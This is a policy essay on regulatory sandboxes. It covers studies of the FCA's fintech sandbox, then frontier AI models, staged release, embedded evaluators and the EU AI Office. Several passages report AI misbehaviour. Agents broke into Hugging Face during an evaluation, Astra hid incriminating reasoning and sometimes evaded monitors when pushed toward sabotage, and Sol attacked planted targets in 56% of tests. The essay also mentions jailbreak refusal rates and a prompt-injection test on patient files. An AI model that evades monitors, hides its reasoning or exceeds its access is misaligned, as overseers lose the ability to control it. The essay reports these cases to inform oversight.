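In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), the main quantitative study, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues examined whether the FCA's sandbox helped fintechs raise money. Fintechs are companies that use new technology to offer financial services. An earlier version, *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), explains the method. The researchers collected data on the capital that British fintechs raised from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019. By then the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups, the first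 in November 2016 and the last in April 2019.

The staggered entry dates gave the researchers a comparison group. Suppose one firm enters in June 2017 and another in July 2018. The FCA judged both good enough to admit, but for about a year only the first has entered the sandbox. If the first firm's funding rises relative to the second's during that year, the sandbox may be the reason.

Firms that entered a sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, or about $700,000, than firms that entered later. Their probability of raising capital rose by 50% in relative terms, so a firm with a 10% chance would go to 15%. A comparison with similar firms that never entered, matched by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender, gave almost the same figure for funding, 15.1%.

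The 2024 article also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to still be in business than comparable firms and patented substantially more. The difference in survival was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be large. Many sandbox firms still failed, according to a count by the news site AltFi reported in eMarketer's *More than one fifth of fintechs in the UK regulators sandbox have collapsed* (2021). A failure rate of more than a fifth can still be a good result if similar start-ups fail more often.

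Cornelli and colleagues considered three explanations for the extra funding: the sandbox could give firms publicity, it could act as a stamp of approval, or advice from its staff could make it cheaper and less risky to comply with the rules. They found no support for publicity alone. The effect was strongest for small and young firms, and new and foreign investors became more common. Both results fit a stamp of approval, because investors know least about the firm in these cases. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the advice was useful to the others.

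Why sandboxes help firms raise money matters for whether to expand them. Finextra's *Sandboxes help fintech startups raise money* reports that the researchers, in their 2020 version, encouraged policymakers to scale up sandboxes. If firms benefit from advice, the regulator can advise more of them just as well by hiring enough staff. But a stamp of approval is valuable because most firms don't have one. If the FCA admitted every applicant, investors would learn nothing from admission.

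### How much is selection?

The FCA chooses firms that have a genuine innovation, a likely benefit to consumers, a need for support and a well-developed plan for testing. Most of these qualities also appeal to investors.

Suppose 100 firms apply to a sandbox that has no effect on whether they raise money. Half are strong, with a 40% chance of raising money in the next year, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. If the regulator accepts 40 strong firms and 10 weak ones, on average 17 of the 50 accepted firms will raise money, compared with 8 of the 50 rejected ones. The accepted firms do about twice as well because the regulator chose more of the strong ones.

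Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this problem, because the FCA selected both, but the timing of entry could still bias the result. A firm with a finished product and a good test plan is ready both to enter the sandbox and to ask investors for money. Cornelli and colleagues found that funding had not been rising faster at early entrants before they entered, which rules out a gradual trend. Firms could still have applied shortly before a funding round they had already planned. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and no longer statistically significant after four. The researchers interpret this as investors reacting to the stamp of approval, but planned funding rounds would produce much the same pattern.

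Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate the effect of taking part in the sandbox from the effect of selection. They also used the first five groups of the FCA's sandbox and matched each young firm with one from the same industry, founded in the same year, that never entered. The averages below come from 46 such pairs for staff numbers and 38 for funding.

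| | Matched firms outside | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Share of quarters in which the firm raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Capital raised per quarter | £722,000 | £402,000 | £325,000 |

Sandbox firms were larger than the others and raised money more often, but they already did so before they entered. After entry, none of the changes in size or funding was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences such as industry and age. (The large sum in the bottom row for firms outside probably reflects a few huge deals, since the amounts varied enormously.)

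The two studies seem to disagree about the same sandbox. Hellmann and colleagues' sample is small enough to miss a real effect, but that only partly explains the disagreement. By a rough calculation from their results, entry changed a firm's chance of raising capital in a given quarter by somewhere between a fall of eight percentage points and a rise of six. The more favourable study's 50% increase, on the earlier rate of 19.6%, would be a rise of almost ten points, which is outside that range. Hellmann and colleagues think the difference may come partly from how each team's statistical model handles the firms' characteristics.

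Supporters usually cite the more favourable figure. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*, a promotional article, quotes the FCA's head of innovation on ten years of success and cites an independent study that put the increase at 50%. A government deciding whether to fund a sandbox should probably assume a smaller benefit, and expect part of it to come from firms being chosen. Deloitte (2018) interviewed participants and found that greater credibility in the market was one of their top reasons for applying.

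### Firms outside the sandbox

A sandbox helps some companies at the expense of others if investors simply move their money to firms with the regulator's approval. In *The Sandbox Paradox*, Knight and Mitchell warn that sandboxes may treat competitors unfairly in this way.

The best reply is Hellmann and colleagues' other finding that when a firm entered the sandbox, more new start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of the other firms there raised money after four quarters. The researchers suggest that firms copy solutions the regulator has already accepted. For example, the first regulated British crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later founders of similar platforms knew the regulator would probably accept the same method.

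That is a good argument for publishing the lessons from a sandbox, but the statistical evidence behind it is weaker. The researchers tested two outcomes at nine points in time each, and 18 tests would on average produce about one "significant" result by chance at the usual 5% level. They report two significant results and a weaker one. The FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

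*The impact of the regulatory sandbox on the fintech industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared fintech venture investment in nine countries that had adopted sandboxes early, and concluded that sandboxes had helped. A study of countries can pick up benefits to firms outside the sandbox, which a study of participants misses. But nine countries is a very small sample, and governments tend to create sandboxes when their fintech industry is already growing. Britain's share of worldwide fintech funding rose from under 15% in 2010–2014 to over 20% in 2015–2019, according to Cornelli and colleagues. The first firms did not enter Britain's sandbox until almost two years into the later period, so something else must have caused at least some of the rise.

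Governments' own figures often include no comparison with firms outside the sandbox. South Korea's Financial Services Commission, in *Overview of Financial Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), counted 380 new jobs at 38 firms and 136.4 billion won of new venture capital at 16 firms. Those firms might have hired as many people without the sandbox.

### What regulators learn

The FCA reviewed its sandbox in 2017, after one year. It had received 146 applications and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test, according to Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report*. About 90% of the firms that tested in the first group had moved towards a wider launch. That figure excludes firms that never tested, and it doesn't show how close the others were to launching. The FCA concluded that the sandbox had cut the time and cost of getting products to market, but said in *Financial Conduct Authority outlines lessons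 learned* that it was too early to judge the overall impact.

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that most of the successes the FCA claimed were successes for the firms. As evidence that it had protected the public, the FCA relied partly on having worked with firms on safeguards tailored to each trial. That work doesn't show that the safeguards prevented any harm.

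The FCA did, however, learn that small start-ups had great difficulty getting authorised as insurers in order to run a test, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA outlines lessons learned in year one of its Regulatory Sandbox* (2017). It might not have noticed how high this barrier was if it had never tried to admit such firms. The barrier may still be justified, because an insurer that fails leaves customers without cover.

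Allen doubts that sandboxes teach regulators much about the wider market, because firms choose to apply. A sandbox gives no information about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that claim the law does not apply to them. The latter are often the ones a regulator most needs to understand. She accepts that what regulators learn from a sandbox may still be valuable.

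Supporters can answer that a regulator doesn't need a representative sample to find an unclear rule. If one careful firm with good lawyers cannot work out what "human oversight" requires of its hiring software, the rule probably needs explaining. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that regulators can use such findings to adjust their rules. This is a good answer for questions about the law, but a regulator still needs a representative sample to estimate how often a problem occurs.

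She also objects that a regulator may become a "cheerleader" for the firms it has admitted, because their failure would look like its own. It gets most of its information from them and may gradually adopt their worldview. It may also be reluctant to share what it learns with other authorities running rival trials.

The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes at length, sees the same closeness as an advantage. He thinks regulators and firms write more effective rules when they work together, and that a sandbox can adapt faster than legislation. He notes that the EU first drafted its AI Act before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. He is right about the speed, and regulators, who need information from industry, learn more by watching a product in use than by reading the company's description of it. But this answers Allen only if someone outside the sandbox team decides whether the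 trial succeeded, and if consumer groups or independent researchers can see the results.

Britain and Norway also run sandboxes on how privacy law applies to AI. In these sandboxes, the authority is probably less likely to become a cheerleader if it only explains the law and does not relax it. Participants' satisfaction would still be a poor measure of success, since firms like free advice from the body that can fine them. A better measure would be whether other companies in the same field make fewer mistakes after the authority publishes its conclusions.

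Regulators have more to learn from a trial when there is no AI law yet. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (2025) uses case studies from Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand to argue that sandboxes can complement slow, traditional policymaking. Case studies like these can show how officials might learn, but showing that the learning improved the rules would require following a rule from the trial to its effects on the public.

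### Special terms that outlast the trial

A sandbox is supposed to end, after which the firm either meets the ordinary rules or stops. Allen draws on law professor Douglas Sarro's study of crypto trading platforms in Canada, where provincial securities regulators had written special terms for the platforms in their sandbox. The regulators kept using the same tools to supervise the platforms long after the firms had nominally left.

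The terms also protected customers less well than one might hope. Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from ordinary securities trading, or after customers had suffered harm serious enough to attract public attention. This is a problem because sandboxes are supposed to help regulators spot new risks early. He concludes that the Canadian experience gives at least some support to the concern that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers.

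A supporter could reply that the realistic alternative was strict enforcement, which would have been worse. If the ordinary rules did not fit crypto platforms, it might have driven customers to foreign websites with no Canadian supervision, while special terms gave the regulators some control. That may justify having special terms, but not leaving them in place indefinitely without a public decision. A regulator can reduce the risk of that by setting an expiry date at the start and requiring a proper rulemaking process to continue the terms.

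The EU's AI sandboxes are much less exposed to this problem than proposals that offer long, renewable waivers, because EU participants get protection from fines but no general exemption that they could hold on to.

### What it costs and how much it delivers

Sandboxes are expensive because staff have to deal with each firm individually. Allen cites a 2019 report by the office of the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for it had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need.

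The same report found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. An innovation office, where officials only advise firms, may get similar results for less money. Allen therefore asks whether a regulator needs a sandbox at all. The finding that chief executives with legal training gained less from the FCA's sandbox supports her, since it suggests that much of the benefit came from advice.

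The best defence of sandboxes is that even if most questions don't need a live trial, some do, such as whether recruiters still use their own judgement, and sandboxes are worth their cost for those. The cost finding also points to bad planning rather than bad value, since a project can go over budget and still be worthwhile. But a regulator that runs out of staff halfway through will supervise the remaining trials badly, which is worse than never having started them.

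Sandboxes are also demanding for firms. Deloitte found that most start-ups underestimated the time and resources needed to prepare for testing, and how hard it was to run a test while serving existing clients.

Trials in several countries at once have delivered very little. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, opened applications for cross-border tests in October 2020. According to Allen, 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Each firm had to meet the entry conditions of every country where it wanted to test. Allen found no later round.

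The EU has a better chance because its member states now share one AI law and common rules for sandboxes, whereas the financial regulators had to reconcile different rules. Authorities will still need to trust each other's work. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) names coordination as one of three main challenges, along with building capacity and attracting companies.

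Applications to the FCA's sandbox rose from 52 in the year to March 2025 to 142 in the following year, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*. The FCA's response to a freedom of information request lists only 14 firms for the later year, although some applications may still have been pending. From its launch to the end of 2023, the sandbox had 629 applications and 172 firms, or about 27% of the number of applications. High demand shows that firms expect to benefit from the sandbox, but not that the public benefits.

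### AI sandboxes so far

Regulators have set up AI sandboxes much faster than anyone has evaluated them. The Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that studies data policy, counted over 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology in 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* notes. Of these, 31 were national sandboxes focused on AI, and more than a dozen others were in development. The initiative's report *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) draws on documents and discussions with experts to explain why and how authorities create sandboxes, which helps people who are designing one, but it does not test whether sandboxes work.

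Counts like these also combine very different schemes. A scheme that lets a hospital try a diagnostic tool on patients counts the same as one that offers a start-up a few meetings with a lawyer. Some of the schemes counted may do little in practice.

The number of working sandboxes in the EU reflects preparation more than results. The European Commission was still settling the details in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Spain's published guides are an achievement, but the high-risk duties they explain do not apply yet, so nobody can check whether firms that used the guides comply better.

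The FCA has promised to evaluate a newer scheme, AI Live Testing, in which financial firms use AI products under its supervision. According to A-Team Insight, a trade news site, the first group was due to start in October 2025 and run for about a year, after which the FCA would publish a report. The report will be more useful than the 2017 self-assessment if it includes the failures and compares participants with firms outside the scheme.

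Allen thinks the case for AI sandboxes is weak because generative AI, which produces text or images, has not shown enough public benefit to justify relaxing the rules. Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites a model that recommended glue on pizza and another that could not count the letters in "strawberry", both from 2024, and models have improved enormously since then. But her argument does not depend on models making such mistakes. A very capable product can make money for its developer while harming the people it is used on, and more capable products can do more harm, so public benefit still has to be shown separately.

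### What nobody has measured

In a passage that Allen quotes, Cornelli and colleagues write that their results do not necessarily mean that sandboxes are "unambiguously welfare-enhancing". Running a sandbox takes public money, and raising capital is one aim among others, such as consumer welfare and financial stability. In 2020 they had noted that sandboxes were too new for anyone to evaluate those effects.

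Five years later, Allen still found no data on them. Nobody has shown whether customers of sandbox firms suffer fewer losses than customers of similar firms, during the trial or afterwards. Nor has anyone compared the rules that regulators wrote after a sandbox with those they would otherwise have written. The claim that sandboxes save time rests largely on the FCA's own account. There is not even a funding study of AI sandboxes comparable to the British ones.

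Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. A regulator could track rejected applicants and record the same outcomes for them as for participants, such as complaints, incidents, time to launch and survival. When more suitable firms apply than it can take, it could choose among them by lottery. The firms admitted and those turned away would then differ only by chance, which would remove the selection problem. Firms might object to a lottery, but it is arguably fairer than choosing between equally good applications, and it would make admission less of a sign of the regulator's approval.

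The main difficulty in measuring a sandbox's effect is that few firms take part. Suppose 60% of comparable firms launch a product within two years, and a sandbox raises this to 70%. A study would need about 350 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The FCA took more than seven years to admit about 175. No single country can realistically admit enough firms, but the EU could if its members recorded the same outcomes in the same way. If each of the 27 members admitted ten firms a year, the EU would have enough participants in less than two years.

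## What changes when the system is a frontier model

Regulators developed sandboxes for products such as payment apps and automated investment advice. A sandbox trial of such a product is reasonable if any harm is limited to the participants, the product's purpose is clear, many small firms can use the lessons, and the regulator can relax a rule that hinders the product. None of these conditions holds well for a frontier model, though all of them can hold for a product built on one.

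### Harm outside the trial

If 500 people try an app that gives bad investment advice, at most about 500 people will lose money. Limiting the number of people who use a frontier model does not limit the number who can be harmed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A trial participant could use that ability to attack a hospital whose patients had not consented to the trial.

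A frontier model can also do damage before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the attack did minimal economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry and not a measured risk, but even a much smaller loss could exceed what a developer can pay. A promise to compensate victims, one of the usual protections in a sandbox, would then be worth little.

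OpenAI tries to contain Astra with automated monitors that check its reasoning and actions and stop tasks that look unauthorised. Unlike a cap on customers, this can work for any number of users. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage and deliberately pushed it to avoid detection, though in OpenAI's other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Monitoring is therefore a good reason to think a trial would be safer, but a regulator shouldn't assume that it will keep any harm inside the trial.

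### Uses nobody has listed

A sandbox plan describes what the product will do and for whom. The FCA could watch human advisers check a platform's investment advice because the platform gave no other kind of advice. A frontier model's users may ask it to draft a contract, write software or explain a chemistry paper, and its developer can't list everything else they will try.

The regulator could limit the trial to one use, such as summarising contracts at ten law firms. That would show whether the model summarises contracts well and whether lawyers check its work. It would show almost nothing about hacking or chemistry, so a good result wouldn't justify releasing the model to everyone. If the regulator allows every use, the trial becomes a small release, with too few examples of each use to learn much about any of them.

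### Few developers and little to relax

Spain could turn what it learned from 12 participants into guides for every firm that makes a high-risk system. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator can talk to all of them directly, and the companies have enough lawyers to work out what the law means. They might still value a regulator's approval. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could benefit a lot from telling investors that a regulator had supervised its newest model, even if the regulator had learned nothing.

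The regulator also has little to waive. US federal law doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A sandbox could relax the EU's requirement that developers evaluate the most capable models, but the regulator would then lose its main source of information about the dangers.

This could change if legislators made approval compulsory. Under a law like the American AI Security Act, a sandbox could let a developer give its model to a small group while the government finished its review. That relief would give developers a reason to accept supervision. The government would still have to rule out the worst dangers before the small group got the model.

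### What 10,000 clean uses show

Frontier models have so many users that the rare harms a small trial misses matter even more. Suppose people use a model 10,000 times in a trial, independently of one another, and nothing goes wrong. By the rule of 3/*n*, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate of incidents is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would still produce about 30,000 incidents.

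| Uses without an incident | 95% upper bound on the rate | Incidents this still allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |

The right-hand column gives the highest number the evidence allows, and the true number may be zero. Whether the regulator can accept 30,000 depends on the harm, since that many clumsy emails would hardly matter but that many break-ins would be a disaster. To lower the figure to one, the trial would need 300 million clean uses, three times as many uses as in the release it was meant to inform.

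The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that people will use the system after release as they did in the trial. People who volunteer for a supervised trial are unlikely to attack anyone while a regulator watches. After release, a criminal who finds a way round the safeguards can use that method thousands of times and share it with others.

Test runs can miss rare failures. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol by simulating more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This comparison is useful for judging which model behaves better in ordinary work. But a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would have about a 95% chance of not appearing in the simulation, and would still happen about 100 times in 100 million tasks.

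Testers can deliberately provoke the danger, which the organiser of a public trial usually can't do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest hacking tasks from the same evaluation and planted a tempting target nearby. A model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

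For example, suppose that one ordinary use in 10,000 offers a model such a temptation, and that the model acts on it 56% of the time. A trial with 10,000 ordinary uses would have about a 57% chance of producing no attempts, although 100 million uses would produce about 5,600. Testers who set up the temptation 100 times would see about 56 attempts. If they saw none, the upper bound would be about 3% of temptations, or 300 incidents in 100 million uses. After 10,000 ordinary uses without an attempt, the upper bound would be 30,000 incidents in 100 million uses.

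That advantage depends on the guess that temptations occur once in 10,000 uses, which someone has to check against real use. The tests also cover only the temptations that testers think of, and a model may leave a planted target alone because it recognises it as planted. OpenAI did not give the number of tests in its post, and the result depends on it. After 20 clean tests, Astra could still give in up to 14% of the time, but after 1,000 the limit would be 0.3%.

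### Where a supervised trial still helps

Provoked tests are a poor way to learn what happens when ordinary people and other companies' software interact with the model. OpenAI expected Astra's new safeguards to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking. Testers can count false alarms on a fixed set of tasks, but they can't easily find out whether a hospital's IT staff will wait for a paused security update, switch to a model with weaker safeguards, or learn to approve every warning without reading it.

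An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, also encounters websites, old databases and other firms' agents that nobody included in the tests. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office environments, where it did much less damage than Sol. That is encouraging, but the environments contained only what the testers had built into them. A supervised trial can reveal a failure that nobody knew to test for, if it is fairly common.

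These are mostly questions about products, and a product can suit a sandbox even when the model inside it does not. For example, a hospital may want to use a frontier model to draft discharge letters. The developer of the letter-writing tool can remove the model's access to the web and other software, limit it to one kind of document, and have a doctor approve each letter. The doctor can then catch most of the harm. The use is known, dozens of other hospitals want the same tool, and data protection law raises questions that a regulator can help answer, so the product roughly meets all four conditions.

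The regulator should check that these limits work, because the model inside the tool can do much more than write letters. For example, a technical test should check whether hidden instructions in a patient's file could make the model send the file to someone else. This should be done before the trial, without involving real patients.

Authorities that run sandboxes for products built on the same model should share incident reports. Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in 5,000 uses, and ten authorities each run a trial with 1,000 uses. Each authority has about an 18% chance of seeing the fault, but together they have an 86% chance. An authority that sees it once may attribute it to the product rather than the model unless others report something similar.

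### Staged release

Developers already run something like a trial when they release a model in steps. On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Paid ChatGPT subscribers and API developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced hacking functions more tightly, giving them first to a small group of testers. More organisations would then get them for defensive work through the Daybreak Blue scheme.

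The delay for ordinary subscribers was partly meant to give defenders a head start. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first so that they could fix weaknesses, and compares this to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. A few days is a short time to repair software that a hospital or bank depends on, so the separate limit on hacking functions probably protects people more than the delay does, provided that the public version refuses dangerous requests.

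When OpenAI used known kinds of tricks to try to get the models to help with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each request were an independent try, someone who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore can't rely on refusals alone. Someone who got past them would still face its other filters and might lose the account, so the chance of a successful attack would be lower.

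A developer learns less about misuse from the first stage of a release like this than the number of users suggests. If one person in 10,000 would try to use a model for a serious attack, 10 million subscribers would include about 1,000 such people. A group of 2,000 employees of vetted organisations would include 0.2 on average, and probably fewer because of the vetting. OpenAI could learn from its first customers whether Astra's safeguards interfered with honest work, but not how well they would stop criminals.

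Commercial pressure also pushes a developer to move quickly from one stage to the next. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users, and that Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to widen access to the restricted functions too.

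OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had reached it, and judged its own safeguards good enough. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority would have agreed to the plan, had the right to stop it, and written a report at the end. Under a binding test, a bad result would have kept the model off the market whatever OpenAI thought.

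A regulator could add much of this without inventing a new procedure. It could require the developer to say in advance how long each stage will last, what evidence it will collect, and which incidents will delay the next stage. The regulator could also reserve the right to order a delay itself. This works only while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because once it publishes them there is no later stage to delay.

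### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Sandbox trials and pre-release tests both come fairly late, when a company may already have used the model internally for months. The Hugging Face attack showed that internal work can hurt outsiders. Evaluators who work inside the company can monitor this earlier period. In September, Amodei proposed that these evaluators check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.

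Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to give such evaluators access, but settling the terms took longer. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced more generous terms. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. It can redact narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

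METR's position was much weaker a few years earlier. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had signed confidentiality agreements, lacked the necessary access, and had no formal role in release decisions.

Not all of Anthropic's evaluators get METR's terms, though. Those in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Some information on that subject should be withheld for good reason, but a government agency would be a better judge than the company under review of what is too dangerous to publish.

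METR's staff also can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries evaluators could leak the architecture, since they may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could matter if, for example, a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read.

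The larger problem is probably capacity. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. They can still do useful work if they choose for themselves what to look at. If they read a random 5% of the records, they have about a 64% chance of finding a problem that appears in 20 records but only a 5% chance of finding one that appears once, so they will be better at noticing recurring problems than at catching a single skipped test.

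Independence is harder to judge. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic, but it also chooses them. METR has at least shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that one kind of catastrophic risk from its models was very low. METR made this criticism even though Anthropic had cooperated by giving it extra confidential material for the review.

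METR can't hold back a model. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas embedded evaluators can tell the public that something is wrong but leave the company to decide how to respond. They also don't see how customers use a product at work, which a sandbox is mainly meant to show.

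Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislators require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing. That would be a clear improvement if the law also had a public body choose the evaluators and act on their reports. Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. If he is right, a model could be too dangerous to release even if evaluators truthfully reported that the company had kept every promise.

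### The sandbox at EU level

EU law allows the AI Office to run a sandbox closer to frontier models than the national ones. Under the Commission's proposal, as summarised on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments share documents, the Office would have set it up "as from 2028". Under the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, the Office "may" establish a sandbox, but there is no start date. The deadline of 2 August 2027 applies only to the member states.

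The sandbox would cover AI systems, not the models underneath them. It would be open to systems from the underlying model's developer or another company in the same corporate group, and to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The law excludes several sensitive areas from the first group, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, products such as medical devices, and some systems from banks, police forces and border authorities. A model developer could therefore apply with a recruitment tool but not with a diagnostic device.

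The priority for small and mid-sized firms fits badly with the rest of the rule. It may help very few of the firms it is meant for, because few small firms train their own general-purpose models. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox, while the company that made the model could take its own recruitment tool to the AI Office.

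The best reason to open the sandbox anyway is that one authority would see both the product and the model. If a trial of a chatbot showed that its safeguards failed unexpectedly, the AI Office could use its separate powers to investigate the model, whereas a national authority would have to pass the problem on. Developers may stay away for that reason. Entry is voluntary, and they would still have to evaluate the model if they joined.

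Timing is another difficulty, because frontier developers release new versions every few months. A trial that takes half a year to arrange and run could easily finish after the developer has replaced the model.

The AI Office would also have to supervise former participants in its own sandbox. It alone enforces the AI Act for the systems the sandbox would cover, and it is responsible for assessing the high-risk ones that need an outside check before sale. The law reduces this conflict of interest by having the Commission delegate the assessments to independent bodies, which the developer pays. It also requires that the Office get adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget process. If the Office is short of specialists, it should probably assign them to evaluating models first, because national authorities can supervise many product trials but have no equivalent power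 over the models.

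## How governments have chosen so far

Most governments use both approaches. They test the most capable models, or ask developers to let them, and offer sandboxes to firms that build products. Governments differ more in how much they can compel companies to do than in which approach they use. How much they can compel depends on their legal powers, their supply of specialists and the companies they want to attract or protect.

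| | Tests | Sandboxes | Power to keep a frontier model off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers must evaluate the most capable models | For AI systems, including high-risk ones | The Commission has it |
| UK | AISI tests the models that developers offer it | In several sectors, including finance and medicine | No specific power |
| US government | Developers can volunteer models for testing | The White House has asked Congress to create them | No specific power |
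| Singapore | Testing companies help firms test their AI products | For developing tests, without legal relief | No comparable AI law |

### The EU and Singapore

The EU's treaties gave it a clear legal mandate to write common rules for the single market, which separate national AI laws would have split. It regulates AI much as it regulates machinery, by making firms show that a product meets requirements before they sell it. The duties on general-purpose models extend this approach to the product's main component, the model. If thousands of products share one model, it makes more sense for the developer to look for the model's faults than for every product maker to try.

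The sandboxes partly offset the burden on product makers. Their aims under Article 57 of the AI Act include legal certainty, competitiveness, evidence for better rules and faster access to the market, especially for small firms.

The Commission got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule, but the Omnibus postponed the duties for products such as recruitment software. The official reason was that the technical standards were not ready, which left firms without the detailed requirements they needed to comply. Politics may also have contributed, because the duties on the most capable models fall on a few large developers, most of them American, while the product duties fall on many European firms that can complain to their own governments. This is an inference, and the missing standards would have been a good enough reason for a delay.

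Singapore had no such duties to postpone. It has no leading frontier developer, and its market is so small that a foreign developer could leave without losing much. Its government therefore probably gains more by helping companies than by threatening them. This may be why its sandboxes produce test methods that others can copy rather than binding verdicts.

### Testing without a law in the UK

The UK has AISI, one of the strongest government testing bodies, but no law requires developers to let it test anything. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would legislate "wherever necessary" but not rely on law alone. He recalled that early laws to protect children in British mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He also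 pointed out that developers distribute increasingly capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself from them.

The comparison supports funding AISI, which has over a hundred technical experts. But unlike the factory inspectors, AISI has no laws to enforce, so a developer that dislikes its findings can ignore them or stop sending it models.

A committee of MPs has made a similar objection. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, and delay or ban releases.

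Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. A separate regulator would need its own specialists, but the separation might help developers stay open with AISI. They might become less open once they realised that AISI's evidence could reach the regulator.

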